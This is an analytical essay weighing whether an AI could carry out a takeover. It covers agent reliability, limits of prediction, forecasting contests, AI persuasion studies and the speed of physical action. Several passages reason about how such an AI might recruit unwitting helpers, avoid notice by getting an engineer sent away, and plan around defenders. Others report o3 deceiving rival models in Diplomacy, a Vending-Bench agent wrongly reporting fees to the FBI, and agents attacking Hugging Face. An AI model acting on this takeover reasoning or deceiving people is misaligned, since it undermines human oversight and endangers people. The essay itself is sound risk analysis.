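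*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that the curves can't show that agents get more reliable as a task goes on, because they mix tasks of different difficulty. Suppose an agent starts 500 hard tasks, with a 50% chance of failing each one per hour, and 500 easy ones, with a 5% chance. It fails 27.5% of them in the first hour. By the fifth hour most of the hard tasks have already failed, so it fails only about 8% of those that remain. The overall failure rate has fallen, although the hourly chance of failure hasn't changed for either kind of task.

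Tasks that take people a similar amount of time seem to vary a lot in difficulty for an AI. In METR's results, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An AI's chance of completing a particular plan might therefore be much higher or lower than its time horizon suggests. It could improve its odds by choosing a plan made up of things it does well, if it could tell which those were.

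### Catching mistakes before they matter

The compounding calculation also assumes that every mistake is final. Let *f* be the chance of a mistake at each step, and *d* the chance that the agent notices and repairs it in time. A plan of *n* steps then succeeds with probability

(1 − *f*(1 − *d*))<sup>*n*</sup>

If any unrepaired mistake ruins a 100-step task, an agent that makes mistakes on 1% of steps and can't repair them has a 37% chance of completing it. Repairing nine in ten mistakes raises that chance to 90% at the same error rate. In a 2025 paper, METR attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

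In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues applied error correction to every move of the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, the researchers made a fresh call to a language model and repeated the call until one answer was several votes ahead of the others. Their system completed the puzzle without an error.

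If each vote is independently right 99% of the time and there is only one possible wrong answer, that answer gets four votes ahead about once in 96 million moves. At that rate, the system has about a 99% chance of finishing a million-move puzzle without a mistake. But the researchers supplied the method for solving the puzzle, and each move had one right answer. Voting also wouldn't help if every copy shared the same misconception, as happened when KataGo's copies all misjudged the same rings of stones.

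Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues had models carry out a long series of simple steps and found that the models did worse when the record of earlier steps contained errors. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before each answer did.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured agents on a simulated corporate network with a chain of 32 dependent steps. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the chain. In April 2026, Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, the institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the chain in 6 of 10 attempts.

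If every step were equally risky, finishing 3 of 10 attempts would mean a success rate of about 96% per step, and the agent would complete about 18 steps on average. The actual average of 22 might mean that the harder steps come late, although ten attempts are too few to be sure. The network also had no defenders. Mistakes wasted time but didn't alert anyone, so the agent had more chances to recover than it would in a real conflict.

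### Work that no program can mark

METR designed its original tasks so that a computer could check the results. Much of the work in a takeover would be harder to check. An AI trying to judge whether an official had become suspicious, for example, might not learn the answer until it was too late.

METR's November update therefore included tasks that depend more on judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, one task was to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

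Results from office work are similarly mixed. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks for its staff without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely with the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 35% for launching them.

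In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that forecasters have relied too heavily on METR's chart. He estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He calculates that extrapolations from METR's results are 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI.

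Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks. The people it pays are new to each project, and an expert who already knew the project might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for that still leaves a three- to fourfold gap. Some of the rest could arise because employees may give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hide part of their progress. Even so, an agent that fails one in five 15-minute jobs isn't close to running a long secret campaign alone.

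### Unfamiliar games and formal puzzles

One explanation for these failures is that agents rely on methods they have seen before. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to prevent this. It consists of small video games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal and the rules by experimenting. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best score by a leading model was 0.5% when the test was released in March.

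In September, the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. With a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory, Astra scored 99.9% on the same day. Much of Astra's remaining weakness on the standard harness may therefore have been in keeping track of what had happened, which engineers can improve without improving the model's reasoning. By autumn, exploring an unfamiliar game was no longer a reasonable example of something agents couldn't do, as it had been in March.

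Formal planning problems require no experimenting because they list the starting facts, the goal, and every available action with its conditions and effects. In a simple example, a robot arm must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Language models used to do poorly on these problems when the plans were long. In 2024, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1-preview solved about 98% of small block-stacking problems, but only 24% of those with 6 to 20 blocks.

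Models have since caught up with some specialised software. The first version of *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) found that GPT-5 solved about as many problems from an international competition as LAMA, a well-established planning program. When the researchers replaced meaningful names such as "block" with arbitrary strings, GPT-5 and the other models tested did worse, although the problems were logically the same. The models were evidently relying partly on familiar words, whereas LAMA doesn't use the meanings of names. Like board games, these problems also come with a complete list of possible actions, which a conflict with humans would not have.

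### Rivals, allies and customers

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and any of them may have lied. Cicero, which Meta announced in 2022, combined a language model with a separate program for planning moves. Over 40 online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than once.

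General-purpose models can now play the same game without a separate planner. In 2025, Alex Duffy and colleagues at the media company Every had several of them play each other. OpenAI's o3 did best, largely because it was good at deceiving the others. This shows that a model can carry out a plan that depends on other players' trust, but o3 deceived only other models, which may be easier to fool than people.

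In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games against each other, simulating crises between nuclear powers. The models reasoned at length about what their opponent believed and whether its threats were credible, and they used tactical nuclear weapons in nearly every game. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when a game had no fixed end, and often lost. When it knew there was a deadline, it escalated sharply and won most of its games. Anyone predicting its behavior from the open-ended games alone, including the other models, would have badly misjudged it. This is a problem for any AI that expects to work out a rival AI's policy by watching it.

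Business simulations test whether an agent can stay consistent for months of simulated time. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine to stock and run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model had some runs that went badly. In one, Claude wrongly concluded that its business had failed and tried to close it. When the simulation kept charging the $2 daily fee, Claude reported the charge to the FBI as a crime.

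The failures didn't cluster around the point where a model's memory filled up, so adding memory might not have prevented them. Results have improved since then. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 in a later version of the test that lasts a simulated year. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so even a model that ran the business steadily for a year missed most of the available profit. Its earnings would still be enough to stay in business, and may be enough for an AI that only needed money to pay for its next step.

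### Limits that better agents would not remove

Most of these weaknesses are specific to current agents. They lose track of what has happened, misjudge open-ended work and miss some of their own mistakes, but they have improved in all three areas within a year. If the length of task that agents can finish half the time keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a working week to a working year in about 20 months. Under Ord's constant-rate model, agents would take about 22 months to become 99% reliable at the tasks they now complete half the time. Both figures assume that the trend continues and that it applies outside software, and evidence from real work gives reason to doubt the second assumption. But low reliability today is weak evidence that agents will still be unreliable in a few years.

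Other limits come from the plan. An agent can repair a mistake only if it can detect and undo it, and some steps allow neither. For example, an AI can't take back a message to a potential accomplice, who may report it without the AI's knowledge. Suppose a plan needs 20 such steps, and each has a 1% chance of failing for reasons outside the AI's control, such as a courier falling ill or a guard changing shifts. Even if the AI makes no mistakes, the plan works only about 82% of the time. The AI could do better by finding a plan with fewer such steps or by preparing alternatives, but more careful execution wouldn't help.

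A failed attempt can also make the next one harder. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, and grew faster after it responded to its agents' attack on the company Hugging Face in July. By contrast, METR's tasks start afresh on each of an agent's six attempts, and nobody makes them harder in between.

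## How far ahead people and events can be predicted

An AI could carry out every step of a long plan correctly and still fail because people or events didn't behave as it expected. The third premise of the strong claim is that the AI's predictions would hold long enough to rely on. How long predictions hold varies enormously, even for things that obey well-understood laws. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but nobody can predict where a pinball will be after a dozen bounces.

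### How small errors grow

When a pinball hits a round bumper, its new direction depends on exactly where it struck. Two balls that start in almost the same place leave the first bumper at slightly different angles, hit the next one further apart, and soon follow completely different paths. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and it is the main feature of chaos.

If an initial error *δ*<sub>0</sub> grows at a steady rate *λ*, its size after time *t* is

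*δ*(*t*) = *δ*<sub>0</sub> · e<sup>*λt*</sup>

The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches Δ, the largest that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting *δ*(*T*) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

*T* = (1/*λ*) · ln(Δ / *δ*<sub>0</sub>)

If Δ is the error of a guess based on past averages, then beyond *T* the forecast is no better than that guess.

In pinball, the error in the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce, so *λ* is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. Suppose a player needs to know the ball's position to within a centimetre:

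| Precision of the first measurement | Bounces the player can predict |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 1.4 |
| 1 micrometre | 5.7 |
| 1 nanometre | 10.0 |
| 1 picometre | 14.3 |

Improving precision a millionfold, from a micrometre to a picometre (about a hundredth of the width of an atom), lets the player predict fewer than nine more bounces. Even with perfect instruments, the player could predict only about 20 bounces, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle limits how precisely anyone can know both the ball's position and its speed.

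The formula has no term for intelligence. A more intelligent player might build better instruments, which reduces *δ*<sub>0</sub>, but how far ahead it can predict increases only with the logarithm of that improvement. The rate at which errors grow matters much more. The planets' orbits are also chaotic, but errors in predicting them take about eight million years to grow fivefold, so astronomers rarely need to account for the chaos.

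Although nobody can predict a pinball's path, a forecaster can predict that it will end up in the drain and use past games to estimate how long that will take. Heninger and Johnson accept that people can often predict the statistics of a simple chaotic system, but they add that in more complicated systems the statistics may themselves change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

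Meteorologists have studied the limits of prediction for longer than anyone. According to Heninger and Johnson, atmospheric simulations become useless after about ten days, when their forecasts are worse than guesses based on the local historical climate. Researchers usually put the theoretical limit for day-by-day forecasts at about two weeks.

In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that cutting the errors in today's starting data to a tenth would extend weather forecasts by at most five days. By the formula above, that means errors double about every day and a half. Heninger and Johnson observe that forecasts have improved roughly linearly over the decades. They suspect this is because computing power has grown exponentially but the problem gets exponentially harder.

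The formula may even be too generous, because it implies that someone with good enough data could forecast as far ahead as they liked. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that this may not hold for the atmosphere, where errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from medium-sized weather patterns to the largest ones, and each halving of the scale multiplies the time by 0.63, a figure from a standard theory of turbulence. An error that begins in arbitrarily small eddies then reaches the largest patterns after

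5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

and no instrument could push the forecast past that point.

Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim tested the two-week limit in 2025 with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model that learned to forecast from past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. They adjusted the starting data for forecasts throughout 2020 to make each forecast match the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average at ten days and were still more accurate than historical averages after more than 30 days.

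This method can't be used to forecast next month's weather, because it requires data on how that weather turned out. It does suggest that forecasters could predict much further ahead with better starting data. But some of the adjustments probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults, because the same adjustments reduced errors by at most 21% in a different model, Pangu-Weather. Tobias Selz and George Craig had also found in 2023 that Pangu-Weather fails to reproduce the rapid growth of very small errors. A model with that fault would make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The two-week limit may turn out to be wrong, but nobody has yet beaten it with a forecast made in advance.

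### Whether people are like the weather

Heninger and Johnson give two reasons why even a superintelligence might barely outperform people at a task. The task may be so easy, like tic-tac-toe, that people already do it almost perfectly. Or it may have a low ceiling, meaning it is so hard that unlimited computing power would not help much. They think some predictions of human behaviour have a low ceiling.

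Their evidence comes from neurons, which can behave chaotically on their own, in small networks and in the sense organs of living animals. The same neurons can also behave regularly, and nobody knows whether chaos in neurons makes a person's behaviour chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson think it probably does for some important aspects of behaviour, but they don't claim to have proved it. If they are right, it would be harder for an AI to control someone precisely over a long period, because it couldn't always predict how that person would respond.

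Some of what people do would be predictable even if the brain is chaotic. An engineer's neurons may fire differently on two mornings, yet the engineer still arrives at work at nine. An AI would have more trouble predicting whether the engineer will open a particular log file that afternoon, and the success of a secret plan might depend on that.

Large groups can be easier to predict than their members, which is the idea behind Asimov's psychohistory. If each of 10,000 employees independently has a 3% chance of being off sick tomorrow, there is a 95% chance that between about 266 and 334 will be absent, but the forecast doesn't identify which ones. It also fails if people influence each other, as they do when flu spreads through an office or when one worried researcher persuades the rest to shut a system down.

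The largest test of how well anyone can predict individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. They invited researchers to use data on 4,242 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine, to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The data included nearly 13,000 variables per family, and 160 teams submitted valid predictions. The organisers scored them with

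*R*² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of guessing the average)

so that a perfect set of predictions would score 1 and guessing the average would score 0. The best entries scored only about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, such as being unable to pay bills, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners. The teams used very different methods, but they tended to go wrong about the same families.

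This shows that the surveys contained little that could predict those six outcomes, but it doesn't show that no observer could do better. The surveys were years apart, and a few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning. An AI that could read someone's messages every day would have far more information, and it might need to predict the next week instead of the next six years. But some of the missing information may not have existed when the predictions were due. After interviewing 40 of the families, researchers concluded in 2024 that people should expect many life outcomes to be hard to predict, even with large datasets and complex algorithms.

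### Whether skill matters less over longer periods

Barak and Edelman argue that skill at processing information helps less the further ahead one forecasts, because uncertainty eventually reduces every forecaster to the same simple rules of thumb. Their argument doesn't require people to be chaotic in any strict sense. They accept that AI could become far better than people at work such as engineering, where others can judge each result when it is finished. But they expect a much smaller advantage in running a company or a country, where it may take years to tell whether a strategy works.

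Some of their evidence is a chart of weather forecasts, based on figures from a Quora answer. Technology has greatly improved forecasts, but their accuracy still falls sharply as they extend further ahead. The chart fits the argument well, although weather is a favourable example because meteorologists know the underlying physics. The chart doesn't show where the same decline begins for politics or business.

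Barak and Edelman also compare Swedish men in different occupations by the cognitive test scores the army recorded when they were young. The scores run from 1 to 9, with an average of 5.

| Occupation | Average score | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640,000 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |
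| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 675,000 |

The leaders have lower scores than the doctors, although most of the leaders earn more. Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on such tests. They concede that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but doubt that companies paying so much for the job would keep overlooking cleverer candidates.

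The same table shows that chief executives of larger companies have higher scores, which suggests that reasoning helps in bigger and more complicated jobs. The 0.1% test is also too strict. Suppose large companies choose the best one in a thousand people for overall leadership ability, and reasoning is only one part of that ability. An average score of 6.7, which is 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, would then imply a correlation of about 0.25 between reasoning and leadership. With that correlation, someone ten standard deviations above average at reasoning would be about 2.5 above average as a leader, or roughly the best of 160 people. Nobody has tested whether the relationship stays the same so far outside the human range.

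One commenter on the essay questioned the distinction between long-term and short-term work, because scientists also pursue goals that take decades. Richard Hamilton planned the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, and Grigori Perelman completed it. Another objected that an AI needs to find only one long-term strategy that gives it a decisive advantage, while Barak and Edelman would have to show that none exists.

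Their argument also does not rule out an AI winning in the medium term. If one weather forecaster's starting errors are a tenth the size of another's, their forecasts will be about equally good for tomorrow, when both are accurate, and for two months ahead, when both are guessing. But for several days in between, only the forecaster with the smaller errors will have a useful forecast. An AI that could complete its plan within such a period would not need to predict any further ahead.

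That period could be long in human affairs. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters, the most accurate people in forecasting tournaments, could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. Differences in skill between people can therefore add about eight months of foresight on some questions, a long time for a plan that might take less than a year.

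### Planning around the unpredictable

A common reply to arguments from chaos is that they would also rule out human planning, which often works. This refutes the claim that chaos makes an AI takeover impossible. It has less force against Heninger and Johnson, who claim only that some abilities have ceilings, or against Barak and Edelman, who compare an AI with people.

Their critics also point out that nobody has shown that people have found most of the regularities in the world. Eclipses must once have seemed as unpredictable as pinball. Most people expect science to keep progressing for a long time, so there must be much left to discover, and a superintelligence might discover it sooner. This is a good reason not to assume that the limit of prediction is just above human ability, but it is not evidence that any particular thing, such as a government's response to a crisis, will turn out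 to be predictable.

Someone who can't predict a system may still be able to control it. A pendulum with a joint in the middle swings chaotically, but shaking its support fast enough can hold it upright, and then its position is easy to predict. According to the physicist Freeman Dyson, the mathematician John von Neumann hoped to control unstable weather by nudging it at the right moments. An AI that couldn't predict whether an engineer would open a log file could arrange for the engineer to be sent to another site that day.

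A small intervention can have large effects in a chaotic system, but the AI can control which effects occur only as far ahead as it can predict them, unless it can keep observing and correcting. Each intervention may also leave a trace. If the AI arranges for an engineer to be sent away, for example, someone might wonder why. Defenders can also interfere, and they can deliberately make themselves harder to predict, such as by choosing at random which systems to inspect.

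Good planners also avoid depending on things they can't predict. The artificial bacteria in Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario spread through the whole atmosphere, so the AI doesn't need to know which way the wind will blow on a given day. This is the best reply to the argument from chaos. It directly supports the weak claim but gives much less support to the strong claim, because an AI that has to answer every human threat can't leave out the unpredictable ones.

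### Human and AI forecasters in 2025 and 2026

If human forecasters were already near the limit of what can be predicted, AI systems should catch up with them and then stop improving. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI not to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the humans work in teams and use simple automated tools. They argue that most of the remaining error is due to chance, which more intelligence can't remove.

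Metaculus, a forecasting platform, has compared a team of its best AI forecasting systems, which it calls bots, with a team of professional forecasters. The scores below are averages per question, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals | Statistically clear lead for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
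| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On Metaculus's usual logarithmic scale, a score of −20 on yes-or-no questions means that the bots typically assigned the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means a probability about 0.3% lower. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professionals by the middle of 2027. By September, Wilson (2026) had reported the spring result in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*. In the summer season, four professionals still finished above every individual bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

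An AI also won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and others came second and fifth. The contest covers events about four months ahead. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the AI. The cup is a weaker test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction than the matches against professionals, because it is open to the public and the human entrants were not necessarily the best available.

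The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports similar progress on its own test. Several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and one from Cassi AI ranked slightly above them on questions taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events. But the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. It planned to collect new predictions from them in the autumn.

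Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026), arguing that the superforecasters in 2024 worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams. It also suggests that AI systems may be copying market prices. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked this more broadly and found that none of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench had clearly beaten the market price, after allowing for the number of comparisons. The 527 include the superforecasters, so the result doesn't favour either side.

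Good Judgment's own evidence that people can beat prediction markets is fairly weak. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports that Good Judgment's forecasters had an average error score of 0.086 on 16 elections, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket (lower is better). But the races all took place on the same day, so the same national swing could have affected many of them, and the comparison didn't include an AI.

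Studies that test AI on past events have produced stronger claims, but *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises against trusting those claims. A model may have learned the answer in training or found it through a search, on a page that someone edited after the event. Live tournaments avoid this problem because the events have not happened yet when the forecasts are made.

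Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore still held at the end of 2026, but only narrowly. AI had caught up with trained forecasters, and nobody had shown that it was meaningfully better. We can't yet tell from the results whether the bots have reached a limit or are in the process of overtaking the professionals. Their small gain between spring and summer could easily be chance, but so could a pause in their progress. If they stay level with the professionals for several years while the underlying models improve, that would be good evidence that both are near the limit of what can be predicted.

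Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, no longer expects better judgement to keep people ahead of AI. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he argues that people often use judgement in place of analysis that would take too long. An AI can do in half an hour what would take him a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He still considers AI's tournament wins closer to exhibition matches than to rigorous contests.

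### Forecasts that a planner would need

Besides forecasting events it doesn't influence, an AI planning a takeover would have to predict how people would respond to each action it might take, and compare the results. Scott Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested such conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute thought the systems had since improved but were still behind the best human forecasters.

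Even an accurate conditional forecast may be a poor guide to action. Companies that hire extra security guards might suffer more break-ins than others, because they hire guards after a break-in. An AI that concluded that guards cause break-ins would plan badly. It could try to adjust for other causes, but it might miss the one that matters. The institute is studying how well AI systems distinguish causes from coincidences in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved position in the game, change one thing and play on, which they can't do in the real world.

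Alexander writes that both human and AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress year after year. An AI that expected to face rival AIs would need to forecast that progress well. Forecasts many years ahead are also largely untested, because current AI forecasters are too new.

Success in tournaments may also overstate how well an AI could predict an opponent in a conflict, because people who suspect that an AI is predicting them can change their plans, as the player in matching pennies can switch from heads to tails. Tournament questions, such as those about the price of oil, are easier because a bot's prediction doesn't change the outcome.

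### Persuading people instead of predicting them

An AI could depend less on prediction if it could talk people into doing what it wanted. Barak and Edelman doubted that intelligence would help much with this, and compared it to persuading a dog to give up a bone. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since tested AI against skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again.

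| Persuader | Average shift in agreement, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. No human persuader had a better estimated effect than the AI's average.

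The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims changed people's minds more, whether or not the claims were true, and participants were poor at noticing false ones. This advantage doesn't require the AI to understand its listener unusually well, and defenders could remove much of it by insisting on short, slow messages.

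The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An AI that needed someone's loyalty for a year would probably have to keep talking to them.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether AI could change what people do. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. They then received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser increased it by about 7 pence.

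Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted only that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They had already dismissed small donations as a test, because people often give to charity voluntarily, so on their own terms the prediction still stands. But it covers only part of what an AI would need. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the person who mixes the proteins doesn't know what the proteins are for and may be earning good money, so the AI doesn't have to persuade anyone to do something they think is against their own interests.

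An average effect also doesn't show how a particular person will react. Of the participants who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. More than half of those who talked to the AI remained unconvinced, which matters little in an election campaign but could expose a secret plan. Suppose each person an AI approaches has a 30% chance of helping and a 10% chance of reporting it, and otherwise does nothing. If the AI asks one person after another until someone helps or reports it, it succeeds 75% of the time (0.3 / 0.4), even with an unlimited number of people to ask. Doubling the chance of help to 60% raises this to 86%. To do much better, the AI would have to know in advance who was likely to report it.

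## Whether an AI could act at once

An AI that finds a willing helper still has to wait for the helper to do the work. A parcel may take two days to arrive, even if the AI chose its contents in a millisecond. The last premise of the strong claim, that an AI could act before humans respond, therefore depends on much more than how fast the AI thinks.

### Deciding, sending, doing and finding out

To act, an AI has to decide what to do, send the command, wait for a machine or a person to carry it out, and learn the result. Each step takes a different amount of time. An AI ordering a new part from a factory might decide in a second and send the order in a tenth of a second. The factory might then need a month to make the part, and the AI might wait another week to learn whether it fits.

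Deciding could speed up the most. Sandberg writes in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, a 2018 paper on the effects of faster computing, that today's computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than ordinary matter allows. Sending signals can hardly get faster, because optical fibre already carries them at about 70% of the speed of light. A signal takes about 0.1 seconds to travel the 20,000 kilometres to the far side of the Earth, and a cable that carried it at the full speed of light would save only 0.03 seconds.

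In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence running on existing hardware to think at least 10,000 times faster than a person. The last column of this table converts each delay into the equivalent human thinking time at that speed.

| Stage | Example | Time | Thinking time at 10,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
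| Sending | Signal through fibre to the far side of the Earth | 0.1 seconds | 17 minutes |
| Carrying out | Automated share trade | under 0.01 seconds | under 2 minutes |
| Carrying out | Missile flight from Moscow to Washington | 30 minutes | 7 months |
| Carrying out | Making computer chips from raw materials | 14 to 24 weeks | 2,700 to 4,600 years |
| Learning the result | Laboratory test that takes a day | 1 day | 27 years |

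The trade and missile times come from Sandberg, and the chip figure comes from a comment by anonymousaisafety that *Contra EY* quotes. The laboratory test is only an illustration. An AI could use these waits to prepare for everything that might go wrong, which no human planner could match, but thinking for 2,700 years would not make the chips arrive sooner.

A strike can also be simultaneous without being fast. In Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario, a timer makes the artificial bacteria act together after they have spread. Even if the bacteria doubled every hour, growing from one to 10<sup>24</sup> would take more than three days. Humans could respond during those days or during the preparation before them, but only if there was something for them to notice.

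### Amdahl's law

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the limits of fast thinking with a three-hour shopping trip, made up of two hours on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour. The trip takes 72 minutes, which is only 2.5 times faster. Even instant travel would make it only three times faster, because the hour in the shop would remain.

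Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 applied the idea to computers with many processors. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*)

For the shopping trip, *p* is 2/3 and *s* is 10, which gives 2.5. As *s* grows, the result approaches 1 / (1 − *p*), or 3.

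In some projects, thinking already takes up very little of the time. *Contra EY* notes that Moderna produced the first batch of its COVID-19 vaccine 45 days after scientists sequenced the virus. Moderna settled on the vaccine's design in about two of those days, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only about two days out of 45.

Under Amdahl's law, the slow part of the job is fixed, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that it often isn't. A shopper who planned a route through the shop might finish there in 20 minutes, which would cut the whole trip to 32 minutes and make it almost six times faster than the original. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a civilization thinking a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. They disagree with the critics about how much of the waiting an AI could avoid.

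### Correcting a plan while it runs

An open-loop plan is fixed in advance, while a closed-loop plan changes as results come in. Yudkowsky's bacteria follow an open-loop plan once the AI has set their timer, unless the AI can still send them instructions.

Feedback can make up for bad predictions. If random currents push a ship about a kilometre off course each day and the navigator never checks its position, the ship will typically be about 10 kilometres off after 100 days, because independent errors add up with the square root of time. If the navigator learns the ship's position every day and corrects the course, the error stays near one kilometre however long the voyage lasts. If each position report arrives nine days late, the error is about three kilometres.

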